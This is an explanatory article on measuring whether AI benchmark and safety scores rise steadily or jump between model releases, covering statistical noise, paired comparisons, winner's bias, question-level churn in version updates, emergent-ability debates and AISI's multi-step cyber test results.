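# Whether AI benchmark and safety scores change gradually or abruptly across model generations

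## What counts as a gradual or an abrupt change in a score

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which developers and researchers use to compare AI models. The tasks might be exam questions with known answers or faulty programs to repair, and the score is usually the percentage that the model gets right. Safety evaluations have much the same form, but they test for harmful, deceptive or biased behaviour, or for dangerous capabilities such as skill at breaking into computer systems, so a high score can be a bad sign.

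Companies publish benchmark and safety scores with new models, and people compare them across releases to judge how fast the technology is improving and whether the newest model is safer than the last. People can roughly predict the next model's abilities from past releases if scores rise at a steady rate, but their forecasts will be wrong if scores jump or the rate changes.

A model generation is a new main release in a developer's line, usually with new training; OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-5 belong to different generations. A version update is a smaller release within a generation, such as Meta's step from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1. Developers choose these names, which are a loose guide to the size of the change. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many benchmarks into one score per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). GPT-5 scored 2.9 points higher on the ECI than o3, an OpenAI model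 released four months earlier. GPT-5.2, named as a version update, scored 3.7 points higher than GPT-5.1, released four weeks earlier.

Every such score is an estimate. Much current practice on this point goes back to *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024), which proposed treating the questions in a test as a random draw from a much larger pool of questions that the test's makers could equally well have used. The model's average on the few hundred or few thousand questions in the test is used to estimate what people want to know, which is its average over the whole pool.

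### One equation, four shapes

Let y(t) be the score at date t, and suppose that something may have changed at date T. Then:

y(t) = a + b·t + d·[t at or after T] + g·max(0, t − T) + error

Here a is the starting level and b is the rate of progress before T. The square bracket equals 0 before T and 1 from T onward, so d is the size of a one-off jump. The coefficient g multiplies a quantity that is 0 until T and then equals the time since T, so g is the change in the rate.

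- **Steady change:** d and g are both 0, and one straight line fits the whole series.
- **Level shift:** d is not 0. If scores rise by 10 points a year and d is 8, every later model stands 8 points above the old line, after one year and after five.
- **Slope change:** g is not 0. With g at 5, the series is on the old line at T, 5 points above it a year later and 10 points above it after two.
- **Reversal:** a later model does worse than an earlier one. A negative d produces a single drop, a g negative enough to outweigh b produces a lasting decline, and an unlucky error term can produce the appearance of either.

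Public-health researchers call this segmented regression and use it to study, for example, whether a new law changed a disease rate. The result can depend on how the equation is fitted. In *Comparison of six statistical methods for interrupted time series studies*, Turner, Karahalios and colleagues (2021) fitted the same equation to 190 published series in six ways, and pairs of methods disagreed about whether a change was statistically significant in 4 to 25% of comparisons. This is partly due to autocorrelation, the tendency of neighbouring points to fall on the same side of the fitted line. The simplest fitting method ignores autocorrelation, which makes its margins of error too small. Successive AI models share data, methods and staff, so their scores are probably autocorrelated too.

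AI series are also short. *The performance of interrupted time series designs* points out that an analyst needs at least two measurements on each side of T to estimate a change of slope at all. A single new model above the old line could reflect a level shift, the start of a steeper slope, or luck. In the public-health studies, T comes from outside the data, since the law took effect on a known day. With AI scores, the analyst often has to estimate the breakpoint from the scores themselves, which makes it easier to find a false break.

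The shape also depends on the scale of the y-axis. A quantity that doubles every six months appears as a straight line on a logarithmic scale and as a steepening curve on a linear one. A percentage score must flatten as it nears 100, regardless of how fast the models are improving.

### Steps that come from the calendar

If two developers' scores both rise steadily by 10 points a year, the one that releases a model every three months will show gains of 2.5 points per release, and the one that waits thirty months will show a gain of 25.

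GPT-3 came out 34 months before GPT-4, according to Obsolete's *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt*, and new models arrived much more often after GPT-4. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter on the GPT-5 release called GPT-4 a step change over GPT-3 but said that GPT-5 was not one over recent OpenAI models. Both judgements are reasonable, but the comparisons differ because GPT-5 had several close predecessors, while GPT-3 had no close successor in public view for much of the time before GPT-4.

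A score can rise sharply between model generations while growing at a nearly steady rate. The research organisation METR defines a model's time horizon as the length of task, in skilled-human time, that it completes at a stated success rate. Epoch AI reports that the horizon at 50% success grew 36-fold from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and 25-fold from GPT-4 to GPT-5, and that both gains fit the longer trend. The first gain took 34 months and the second took 29, so the horizon doubled on average every 6.6 months and then every 6.2 months.

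The ECI allows a closer look at the second leap, because it covers the models in between.

| OpenAI model | Release | ECI | Gain on the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | |
| GPT-4 Turbo | April 2024 | 127.6 | 1.4 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 128.8 | 1.2 |
| o1-mini | September 2024 | 136.6 | 7.8 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 6.0 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 147.1 | 4.4 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 | 2.9 |

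Someone who saw only the first and last rows of the table would report a jump of 24 points. With the intermediate releases included, no single step exceeds 8 points. Progress was slow until mid-2024 and faster from o1-mini on, but the table doesn't settle whether the slope changed.

Noise can also make a rising series appear to fall. The June 2023 update of GPT-4 has an ECI 4.3 points below the March original, but Epoch AI's 90% intervals for the two scores overlap, at roughly 121 to 130 for March and 116 to 124 for June. The two scores alone are therefore weak evidence of a decline, though the overlap does not prove that the versions were equally good.

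### Where the noise comes from

Noise is variation in a score that would occur even if the model had not changed. Some of it comes from the choice of questions. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives the example of two models that answer 100 true-or-false questions, one getting 50 right and the other 52. Even if each model always answers a given question the same way, the second is not reliably better, because another 100 questions could easily have favoured the first.

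A model's answers also vary between runs. It normally picks each word partly at random, so it can answer the same question correctly on one run and incorrectly on the next. Wang separates the two sources of variation with a standard identity, in which the total variance is the variance of the questions' expected scores plus the average variance of the answers to a given question. Asking each question several times and averaging the results shrinks only the second part. Miller calculates the effect when the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across questions. Asking every question twice removes a third of the total variance, asking four times removes half, and no amount of repetition removes more than two thirds.

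Repeating a benchmark can therefore mislead, because the spread between runs measures only the answer noise and leaves out the question noise. Wang criticises the published error bars of Terminal-Bench, a set of fewer than 100 command-line tasks, for this omission. Lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how random the output is, does not help much either. In Wang's measurements on a code-reasoning test, a lower temperature reduced the answer noise but raised the question noise, and the total stayed about the same.

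Adding questions to a test does not average out the effects of prompt wording or grading, because the same choice applies to the whole test. A certain phrasing may suit one model, for example, or an AI judge may score a certain style of answer too highly. Such an effect cancels in a comparison only when it affects both models equally. *Why AI Evaluations Need Error Bars*, from the 2026 machine-learning conference ICLR, also lists differences in hardware and in the test environment as sources of error.

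How much this matters in practice is less well established, but one estimate is large. Messing (2026), as summarised in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), found that typical evaluation pipelines produce standard errors that are 40 to 60% too small. If that holds for a given test, a difference that appears to be twice its standard error is only 0.8 to 1.2 times the true standard error.

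### A three-point gain, tested two ways

The standard error is the typical distance between an estimate and the true value. For right-or-wrong questions, it is the square root of p(1 − p)/n, where p is the share of right answers and n is the number of questions. If an old model scores 80% on a 500-question benchmark and a new one scores 83%, the standard errors are 1.79 and 1.68 percentage points.

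If the two scores came from separate sets of questions, the standard error of their difference would be the square root of 1.79² + 1.68², or 2.45 points. Dividing the 3-point gain by this standard error gives a z-score of about 1.2, well short of the 1.96 that researchers conventionally require to call a difference statistically significant. If the models were equally good, z would be beyond 1.96 in either direction 5% of the time.

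But both models answered the same questions, so we can use a paired comparison. This scores each question +1 if only the new model was right, −1 if only the old one was, and 0 if both were right or both were wrong. If the new model gained 35 questions and lost 20, the net gain is 15 questions out of 500, the same 3 points. The variance of these differences is 55/500 − 0.03², or 0.109, so the standard error of their average is the square root of 0.109/500, or 1.48 points. The z value is now about 2.0.

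The gain is unchanged, but its uncertainty is smaller. The unpaired calculation allows for the possibility that one model got easier questions, which cannot happen when both models answer the same ones. In Miller's notation, the paired variance equals the unpaired variance minus twice the covariance of the two models' scores. This covariance is usually positive because models tend to do badly on the same questions (the correlation in this example is 0.64), so pairing usually reduces the variance.

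The result is less certain than "significant" suggests. By an exact calculation, a fair coin would split the 55 changed questions at least as unevenly as 35 to 20 about 6% of the time. The example also has fewer changed questions than is typical, which makes the result look slightly stronger. Wang compared over a hundred thousand pairs of models and found that the paired variance is usually close to p(1 − p). At 80% accuracy, that implies about 80 changed questions instead of 55, and the same net gain of 15 would then give a z of about 1.7.

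The number of changed questions matters as much as the net gain. A net gain of 15 questions gives a z of 3.9 if there are 15 gains and no losses, but only 1.2 if there are 90 gains and 75 losses. Cacioli (2026) stresses in *Beyond the Mean* that the same small average gain can hide very different patterns of gains and losses in real updates.

Related questions require another correction. Some reading tests have many questions about each passage, and a model that misreads a passage may fail them all. Miller recommends treating all the questions about a passage as one unit. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions on 588 passages, this tripled the standard error, from 0.44 to 1.34.

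### Power, or what a test could have found

Statistical power is the probability that a test will detect a real difference of a given size. Suppose the new model is truly 3 points better, and someone repeats the 500-question comparison many times, with new questions each time. The paired test would find a significant difference in a little over half of the repetitions, and the unpaired test in less than a quarter. A result of "no significant change" from a test of this size is therefore weak evidence that the model stayed the same. This matters especially for safety scores, where the claim is often that a new model is no worse than the last one.

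Miller turns the point into a formula for the number of questions:

n = (z_α/2 + z_β)² · (ω² + σ_A²/K_A + σ_B²/K_B) / δ²

The smallest difference worth detecting is δ, and ω² is the variance across questions of the difference between the two models' expected scores. The σ² terms are each model's answer noise, which the tester can divide by K by asking every question K times. For the usual 5% rate of false alarms and 80% power, the first bracket is 1.96 + 0.84. In Miller's example, where ω² is 1/9 and there is no answer noise, detecting a 3-point difference takes about 969 questions. Because δ is squared, detecting a 1.5-point difference would take four times as many.

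Many benchmarks are much smaller. HumanEval, for example, has 164 programming problems. Wang calculates that, for models near 50% accuracy, an unpaired comparison on HumanEval can confirm only differences of at least about 11 points. Pairing alone lowers this minimum to 8 points, and combining pairing with averaging over repeated answers lowers it to between 2 and 4. All of Wang's data come from tests of correctness, so it is unclear whether the same holds for safety evaluations.

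The formulas break down on very small tests. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, argue against using the usual normal-theory error bars on tests with fewer than a few hundred questions. In the extreme case where a model gives no harmful answers to 30 requests, the formula above gives a standard error of zero, even though the model's true rate of harmful answers may be above zero.

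### Why the best score so far is too high

Claims about the pace of AI often rest on a frontier series, the best score reached by any model up to each date. Taking the best score introduces a bias that no single model's error bar shows. If ten models are equally skilled, their scores will still vary by chance, and the top scorer will be the luckiest. *Sharp Bounds on the Winner's Bias under Independent and Nonnegatively Correlated Noise* (Viakhirev, Borodin and Mkrtchian, 2026) tabulates the size of this bias. By its figures, when noise is independent and normally distributed, the best of two equal models scores 0.56 standard errors above the true value on average, the best of ten 1.54 and the best of fifty 2.25. On a 500-question benchmark where every model's true score is 80%, the record would rise on average from about 81% with two models to 82.8% with ten and 84% with fifty, even though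 nobody had built a better model.

This effect is smaller on public benchmarks because the models share the questions. A set of questions that happens to be easy raises all their scores together and does not help one model overtake another. If every pair of the ten models had the correlation of the worked example, the expected excess would fall from 1.54 to about 0.9 standard errors. Viakhirev and colleagues also measured the benefit of sharing questions on eight configurations of one small language model, with a budget of 64 questions from a multiple-choice test. Giving each configuration its own 8 questions overstated the winner's score by 18.9 points, compared with 3.1 points when all eight answered the same 64. Much of that difference comes from testing each configuration on more questions.

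Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimated how much picking the highest scorer overstates the top score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software-engineering tasks with 173 entries at the time. They drew random subsets of the tasks, ranked the entries on each, and recorded how much higher the winner scored on the subset than on the full set. After rescaling to 500 tasks, the average excess was 0.9 points. Subtracting this bias lowers the two tied leaders from 79.2% to 78.3%. The record rose 13 times in 2025, by a median of 0.8 points, and 7 of those rises were smaller than the estimated bias.

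Those seven rises may still be real, because the record that each one replaced was inflated too, so part of the bias cancels. A paired comparison of the new leader with the old one is a better check, but it still favors the new model, since people run it only when that model has already come out ahead. Using half of the tasks to pick the leader and the other half to score it avoids this problem. Xu and colleagues used such splits on 14 benchmarks to test their correction, which reduced the average error in the leader's score from 2.38 points to 0.73.

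## Small version updates examined question by question

Cacioli tested two pairs of small open models to see how many gains and losses make up a small change in the average. The pairs were Meta's Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, with 8 billion parameters each, and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 and Qwen 3, with 7 and 8 billion. Qwen 3 is named as a new generation, unlike Llama 3.1, but its gain was also small.

All four models answered the same 2,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark with ten options per question. The sample had 500 questions each from physics, law, psychology and economics. Cacioli asked each model every question ten times. Llama's average rose from 37.0% to 38.6%, and Qwen's rose from 44.9% to 47.7%.

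### The Reliable Change Index

With ten answers to each question, a single question has a score of its own, such as 3 out of 10 for the old model and 7 out of 10 for the new one. Some of that difference may be luck. Clinical psychologists have the same problem when a patient's questionnaire score improves during therapy, and in 1991 Jacobson and Truax proposed the Reliable Change Index to deal with it. Cacioli's version treats each question as a patient:

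RCI = (p_new − p_old) / S_diff

S_diff = √(SEM_old² + SEM_new²), where SEM = SD · √(1 − r)

Here p is the share of correct answers out of ten, and SD is the standard deviation of p across the questions. The reliability r is the correlation between scores on two random halves of the ten answers, corrected for the halves' shorter length. If the halves always agreed, r would be 1 and the measurement error, SEM, would be 0. An index above the usual 1.96 counts as a reliable improvement, and one below −1.96 as a reliable decline. These cutoffs have a nominal false-alarm rate of 5%.

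Llama reliably improved on 11.0% of the 2,000 questions and reliably worsened on 10.3%. Qwen reliably improved on 15.3% and worsened on 12.7%. The net gains were 1.6 and 2.8 points, but results changed on 21% and 28% of the questions. Cacioli calls these changes in both directions churn. The losses also cluster by subject. Llama 3.1 did better overall but worse in physics, where it improved on 66 questions for every 100 on which it worsened. Qwen 3 did worse in law, with 80 improvements per 100 declines.

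### How much of the churn is noise

The cut-off is more lenient than it looks. Cacioli reports S_diff as 0.085 for Llama and 0.055 for Qwen, so a change has to exceed 0.167 or 0.107 to count. Since p moves in steps of 0.1, a difference of two answers in ten is enough for either pair. If an unchanged model has a 50% chance of getting a question right, two sets of ten answers will still differ by two or more correct answers about half the time. Even at a 10% or 90% chance, this happens about a quarter of the time.

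This happens because S_diff is an average over all questions, including many that a model gets right every time or wrong every time. Results on those questions don't vary, so the average error is far below the error on a question of middling difficulty. Cacioli lists the use of a single error figure as a limitation, but reports finding even more reliable change with separate figures for each level of difficulty. That is hard to reconcile with the arithmetic for middling questions.

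The size of the changes is better evidence. If no question's true success rate had changed, the number of correct answers out of ten would shift by at most about 1.8 on average, the value for questions with a 50% success rate. Cacioli found an average shift of 3.1 for Llama and 6.7 for Qwen, after leaving out questions that both versions always got right or always got wrong. The shift was four or more on about 300 questions for Llama (15% of the benchmark) and 470 for Qwen (24%). Noise probably accounts for a good part of Llama's changes but only a small part of Qwen's.

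Cacioli excluded questions that both versions of a model always got right or always got wrong, which inflates the churn rate among the remaining questions. Llama 3 got 906 questions wrong every time and 524 right every time. Of these 1,430 questions, 1,048 had the same score under Llama 3.1 and were excluded. The other 382 stayed in the analysis because their scores changed, and they make up 40% of the 952 remaining questions. The equivalent share for Qwen is 56%. Qwen's churn rate is 86% among the remaining questions and 28% across the full benchmark.

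Regression to the mean, the tendency of extreme scores to be less extreme on a second measurement, also affects which questions appear to improve. A model with a 70% chance of answering a question correctly may get nine out of ten by luck, but its expected score on the next ten tries is still seven. The ends of the scale add to the effect, because a score of zero cannot fall and a perfect score cannot rise. Among the Llama questions with an old score of 20% or less, 163 improved and none worsened, while among those with an old score of 80% or more, 105 worsened and none improved. Because of these effects, the counts don't show that the update made the model better at hard questions and worse at easy ones.

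Cacioli answers that regression to the mean does not depend on subject, so it should not make Llama worse at physics and Qwen worse at law. This seems right, because lucky and unlucky answers would roughly cancel over 500 questions, leaving a subject's average about where it was. But two pairs of models are too few to show how common such reversals are.

### A permutation check that may test something else

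Cacioli also ran a permutation check, which shuffles the labels "old" and "new" a thousand times and counts the reliable changes each time. For Qwen, the number of improved questions (306) exceeded the 95% limit for chance (299). The number of worsened questions (254) did not exceed the limit, and Cacioli accepts that chance could have produced that many.

However, the check appears to test whether gains outnumber losses, because swapping the labels on a question turns a gain into a loss of the same size. If so, it does not test whether the changes themselves are larger than noise. The limits also look like those for coin tosses. If a coin toss decided the direction of each of Qwen's 560 changes, a given direction would come up more than about 299 times in only 5% of trials. The same calculation for the 426 changes in the Llama pair gives about 230, and Cacioli's limit is 229. Qwen's gains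 and losses could not both exceed 299, because they total 560.

In the Llama pair, both directions exceed the limit, but only with the larger of two conflicting sets of counts. Cacioli reports 321 improved and 270 worsened questions among the 952 left after the exclusions, while the percentages for the full benchmark imply only 220 and 206. Both sets cannot be correct, because a subset cannot contain more changed questions than the full benchmark. Llama's churn rate could be 21% or almost 30%, depending on which counts are correct. Qwen's counts agree.

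### The same models with one answer per question

A near-repeat of the experiment gives similar rates. In *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, Sheng and Lu (2026) tested the same four models on 3,000 MMLU-Pro questions, taking one answer per question and having the models always choose the most probable option. The gains shown in the table for this study are calculated from its reported losses and net changes.

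| Update | Study | Net change (points) | Questions gained | Questions lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 to 3.1 | Cacioli | +1.6 | 11.0% | 10.3% |
| Llama 3 to 3.1 | Sheng and Lu | −0.6 | 8.6% | 9.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 to 3 | Cacioli | +2.8 | 15.3% | 12.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 to 3 | Sheng and Lu | +2.1 | 14.3% | 12.2% |

The net change for Llama even has the opposite sign. The studies used different questions and settings, and with so many individual results changing in both directions, a two-point difference between the studies is not surprising.

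Collecting only one answer per question is a cruder measure. Cacioli compared the two methods on the Llama pair and found that single answers missed 42% of the reliable changes, mostly because a success rate can change a lot without changing the most likely answer. Of the 329 changes that appeared in single answers, 25% were not reliable by the index. The index's lenient cut-off makes it a questionable standard, so both error rates are rough.

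Some single-answer changes come from guessing. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, estimate how many by assuming that a model either knows the answer or picks at random among k options. Each lucky guess then comes with k − 1 wrong ones on average, so the share of lucky answers is (1 − a)/(k − 1), where a is the model's accuracy. A loss by pure chance needs a lucky guess before the update and a wrong answer after it:

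chance losses = (1 − a_old) · (1 − a_new) / (k − 1)

With ten options and the accuracies in Sheng and Lu's data, the formula gives 5.2 points for Llama and 3.7 for Qwen. Guessing could therefore explain more than half of Llama's losses but less than a third of Qwen's. The formula assumes that the two versions guess independently. Related models may well tend to pick the same wrong option, and if so, the formula overstates the role of luck.

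Scores can also change when the model hasn't, because computers round numbers during a calculation, and different hardware or a different batch of requests can alter the rounding enough to change an answer. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, put the share of questions whose score changes at about 10% when engineers optimise a model only to run faster or more cheaply. In Sheng and Lu's data, the share after the updates was 18% for Llama and 26% for Qwen.

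Churn also varies with the type of task. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems on which the models wrote out their reasoning, Llama 3.1 got wrong 8.1% of the questions that Llama 3 had got right, compared with 29.1% on MMLU-Pro. For Qwen, the figures were 2.6% and 29.3%. But churn can also be high on open-ended tasks. An update to the French company Mistral's model lost 248 of 449 right answers on MATH, a harder mathematics benchmark, even though its overall score rose by 1.8 points.

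All of these models are small, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and Cacioli ran compressed copies of them. Evidence on larger models is more limited. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) covers several commercial models that mark essays, including Anthropic's Claude Sonnet. Sonnet's agreement with the reference marks, on a scale with a maximum of 1, rose by 0.03 to 0.06 from version 4 to 4.5, then fell by 0.09 to 0.13 from 4.5 to 4.6. An update of a larger model can therefore reverse an earlier gain, but these figures are averages and don't show how many essays were marked closer to the reference, or further from it, after each update.

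### The 2023 dispute over GPT-4 and prime numbers

In a well-known earlier case, the result depended on which questions were in the test. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, asked the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 whether each of 500 numbers was prime, with an instruction to think step by step. Accuracy fell from 97.6% to 2.4%. The accuracy of GPT-3.5, an older model, rose from 7.4% to 86.8%.

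Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) pointed out in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that all 500 numbers in the original test were prime, so a model that always answered "yes" would have scored 100% and one that always answered "no" would have scored zero. They ran the same models on 500 composite numbers, each the product of two primes above 30. The March version of GPT-4 almost always called these numbers prime, and the June version almost always called them composite. This suggests that the update changed the model's default answer and that neither version could tell primes from composites.

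Chen and colleagues later added 500 composite numbers to their test. On this balanced set, accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, the figures that Cacioli and others now cite. The June version classified 98.7% of the numbers as composite, so it was right about nearly all the composites and almost none of the primes, which puts its accuracy close to 50%.

The March figure is harder to explain as a default answer, since always answering "prime" would have earned only 50%. If the March version still got 97.6% of the primes right, it must have got about 70% of the composites right to average 84%. The choice of composites may explain the conflict with Narayanan and Kapoor's result. Most composite numbers have a small factor such as 2, 3 or 5 that makes them easy to recognize, but Narayanan and Kapoor's set had no such numbers.

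The revised test therefore shows that GPT-4 performed worse with that prompt, but not that it had lost an ability. Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish a model's capabilities, which it acquires in months of expensive initial training, from its behaviour, which developers adjust often and cheaply through fine-tuning. The June version had largely stopped following the instruction to reason in steps, and its average reply shrank from 821 characters to 4. A different prompt might have brought the reasoning back. Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that the reasoning had contributed much to the March version's answers, because that version typically listed the possible divisors and then declared the number prime without dividing by any of them.

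The same study has a clearer example of changed behaviour. On 50 easy programming problems, the share of GPT-4's answers that ran as submitted and passed the tests fell from 52% to 10%. The June version had begun to put formatting marks around its code, which the automatic judge rejected. The score is therefore weak evidence about whether the code itself had got worse. But developers whose software ran GPT-4's output directly would have had to change that software, and Narayanan and Kapoor accept that a change in behaviour can disrupt such users as much as a lost capability.

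## All-or-nothing scoring and apparent jumps

The automatic judge that rejected GPT-4's programs over their formatting gave no partial credit. Many benchmarks are scored this way. Since 2022, researchers have argued about how many of the sudden improvements in AI come from such scoring rules and how many come from the models.

### Emergent abilities and the "mirage" reply

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't. It plots the scores of five families of models against training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train each model. On eight tasks, the smaller models did no better than guessing and the largest did much better. GPT-3's score on short arithmetic problems, for example, stayed near zero over several orders of magnitude of compute and then rose sharply at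 13 billion parameters. On MMLU, an exam benchmark with 57 subjects, models with about 10 billion parameters scored at about chance, while models with 70 to 280 billion scored well above it. Wei and colleagues concluded that extrapolating from the smaller models could not have predicted these abilities.

Some of these curves have very few data points. On Word in Context, a test of word meanings, the evidence for a jump is that Google's PaLM did much better with 540 billion parameters than with 62 billion. The larger model took about ten times as much compute, and there was no PaLM model in between, so a gradual improvement would have looked the same.

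Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that most of the jumps came from the choice of metric. They worked with the GPT-3 family and with BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tasks that had supplied many of the examples. When they replaced all-or-nothing scores with continuous ones, most of the jumps became smooth curves. According to *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025), Schaeffer and his colleagues accepted that some jumps could be real and encouraged researchers to look for them inside the models.

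Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection, warning that a rule requiring an exact match with a long answer could make a series of small improvements look like a sudden one. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they also found that cross-entropy loss, which falls as the model gives more probability to the right answer, was already improving among small models whose benchmark scores were flat. But they thought the scoring rule was at best an incomplete explanation, because sudden rises also appeared on multiple-choice tasks, where there is no long answer to get partly right. This argument is weaker than it seems, since multiple-choice scoring is all-or-nothing too. A model whose probability for the right option climbs from 5% to 30% gets no credit if it still gives another option a higher probability.

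*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes emergent abilities as one of the most interesting effects of scaling but reports that researchers still disagree about how sudden they are.

### How steady gains turn into a jump

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) puts the critics' argument in a formula. Let Z_s be the underlying quality of a model's answers at scale s, and let τ be the quality that the benchmark requires. The benchmark then reports

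A_s = P(Z_s > τ)

Suppose the quality of a model's answers follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The first model's average is 3 below the requirement, and each new model raises the average by 1. The first five models would score 0.1%, 2%, 16%, 50% and 84%. Although each gain in quality is the same size, the second model seems barely better than the first, while the fourth seems like a breakthrough. If answers varied less in quality, the scores would rise even more steeply.

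Long tasks have a similar effect. Suppose a task has n steps, the model succeeds at each with probability p, the steps are independent, and one failure ends the run. The chance of finishing is pⁿ. The average number of steps completed is p + p² + … + pⁿ, because the model completes a given step only if it has also completed all the earlier ones. For a task with 32 steps:

| Success per step | Chance of finishing | Average steps completed |
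|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.1% | 4.0 |
| 90% | 3% | 8.7 |
| 95% | 19% | 15.3 |
| 98% | 52% | 23.3 |
| 99% | 72% | 27.2 |

None of these columns contains a real discontinuity, but small samples can make it look as if one does. A model with a 3% chance of finishing each run will fail all of ten runs about 70% of the time, scoring the same as a model that could never finish.

Real steps are rarely independent or equally hard. If a model always succeeds at 31 steps and succeeds at the last one 30% of the time, it finishes 30% of its runs, but the formula predicts 49% from its average success rate of 98% per step. Differences between runs make the prediction too low instead. If the model makes no mistakes in half of its runs and succeeds at 90% of steps in the other half, it finishes 52% of the time, but the formula predicts 19% from the average of 95%.

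The ability to recover from mistakes matters even more. Suppose a model succeeds at 90% of steps, and a new version learns to notice each failure and make a second, independent attempt. Its success per step rises to 99%, and its chance of finishing rises from 3% to 72%. This jump in completion reflects a real new skill. *CyScenarioBench*, from Irregular, a company that tests AI models for cyber risk, reports that models commonly do well on individual tasks but fail when they have to put those tasks in order or fix errors they caused. Success rates on separate tasks would therefore overstate their chance of finishing a long one.

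### The UK's 32-step network test

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a test with this structure called The Last Ones, which simulates a 32-step attack on a company network. AISI estimates that the attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, published by AISI in April 2026, gave the first results for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. The model averaged 22 steps and was the first to finish, in three of its ten runs. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16 steps over ten runs and never finished.

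Completions went from zero to 30%, while the average number of steps rose by 38%. Under the simple formula, averages of 16 and 22 steps correspond to success rates of 95.3% and 97.6% per step, so Mythos Preview would have made about half as many errors per step. That is a large improvement in reliability rather than a new ability.

However, the formula doesn't fit these results very well. It predicts that Opus 4.6 would finish 22% of its runs and Mythos Preview 46%. Ten runs per model are too few to rule the formula out, but the failed runs also suggest that some steps are much harder than others. Mythos Preview's ten runs averaged 22 steps and three of them reached 32, so the other seven averaged about 18. Under the formula, those failed runs would have averaged 13. Mythos Preview seems to have completed the early steps fairly reliably and then got stuck.

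AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes a similar pattern in GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI notes that the cause of such a stall is unclear, because the model may lack either the skill for that step or the ability to keep a long operation going. Such stalls also mean that the average number of steps completed is an uneven scale, since getting past one hard step may take more skill than the previous five.

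Mythos Preview's seven failed runs averaged only about two steps more than Opus 4.6. Most of the six-step gain in its average therefore comes from the three finished runs, which also produced the jump in completions. This makes the average less useful as a check on the completion count.

With only ten runs per model, luck could also explain the difference. If two models had the same chance of finishing, and three of their twenty runs succeeded, all three successes would come from one model about 21% of the time. Results for two other models make luck a less likely explanation. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May, reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 also failed to finish in ten runs, and that its successor, GPT-5.5, finished three times in ten. Together, the two older models finished none of 20 runs and the two newer ones finished 6 of 20. A split this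 uneven would arise by chance about 2% of the time, although we chose this grouping after seeing the results.

In the same post, AISI reported that a later checkpoint of Mythos Preview, a newer state of the same model, finished 6 runs out of 10. On this test alone, the improvement from three to six could easily be luck, since two equally good models would differ by at least that much about 37% of the time. But the later checkpoint also finished a second simulated network, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts, which no model had done before. AISI concluded that notable jumps in capability do not always require a new release. AISI gave no average number of steps for the later checkpoint or for GPT-5.5, but the checkpoint's six finished runs mean it averaged at least 19. If every step had the same chance of success, raising that chance from 96.3% to 98.4% would be enough to raise the completion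 rate from 30% to 60%.

Whether a model finishes also depends on its token budget. AISI stopped each run after 100 million tokens (the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes), and Mythos Preview was still making progress at that limit. Opus 4.6 finished no runs within this budget, but it might have finished some with a larger one.

### Jumps that survive a change of metric

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, found that some sudden improvements remain under continuous metrics, so scoring rules do not explain all of them. They trained more than 30 models, with 300 million to 32 billion parameters, from scratch on the same mixture of English and Chinese text and tested them on 12 datasets. They compared the models by pre-training loss, the average error in predicting the next token of the training text.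 Models with the same loss got about the same scores, whatever their size.

On eight of the datasets, scores improved steadily as the loss fell. On the other four, which were MMLU, the GSM8K mathematics problems and a Chinese counterpart of each, the models did no better than guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2. Du and colleagues then re-scored MMLU and its Chinese counterpart with two continuous metrics: the probability the model assigned to the right option, and the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the right answer, so lower is better. Both metrics began to improve once the loss fell below a threshold.

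The Brier score had also fallen before the threshold, but Du and colleagues reply to the critics that a lower score does not always mean better performance on the task. For example, on a question with four options, a model that picks one at random with complete confidence has an average Brier score of 1.5, while a model that gives each option a 25% probability scores 0.75. The score can therefore halve when a model becomes less sure of its guesses, even if it has learned nothing about the subject.

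This is strong evidence that emergence is not only a matter of metrics, but the change was less abrupt than the word "jump" suggests, because scores climbed gradually below the threshold. In the trend equation, this is a slope change without a level shift. A forecaster who had seen only the flat part of the curve still couldn't have predicted the rise, because nothing in those scores shows where it will begin.

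*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* shows that chance in training can produce a much sharper break. The 2025 study compared models that differed only in their random seed, the number that fixes the random choices in training. On addition problems of unfamiliar length, the models split into a high-scoring and a low-scoring group. To check whether exact-match scoring had caused the split, the researchers switched to a continuous metric, the largest error on any single token of the answer. The two groups remained. This metric is still strict, because one badly predicted digit determines the whole score, but it has no cut-off that could create two groups by itself.

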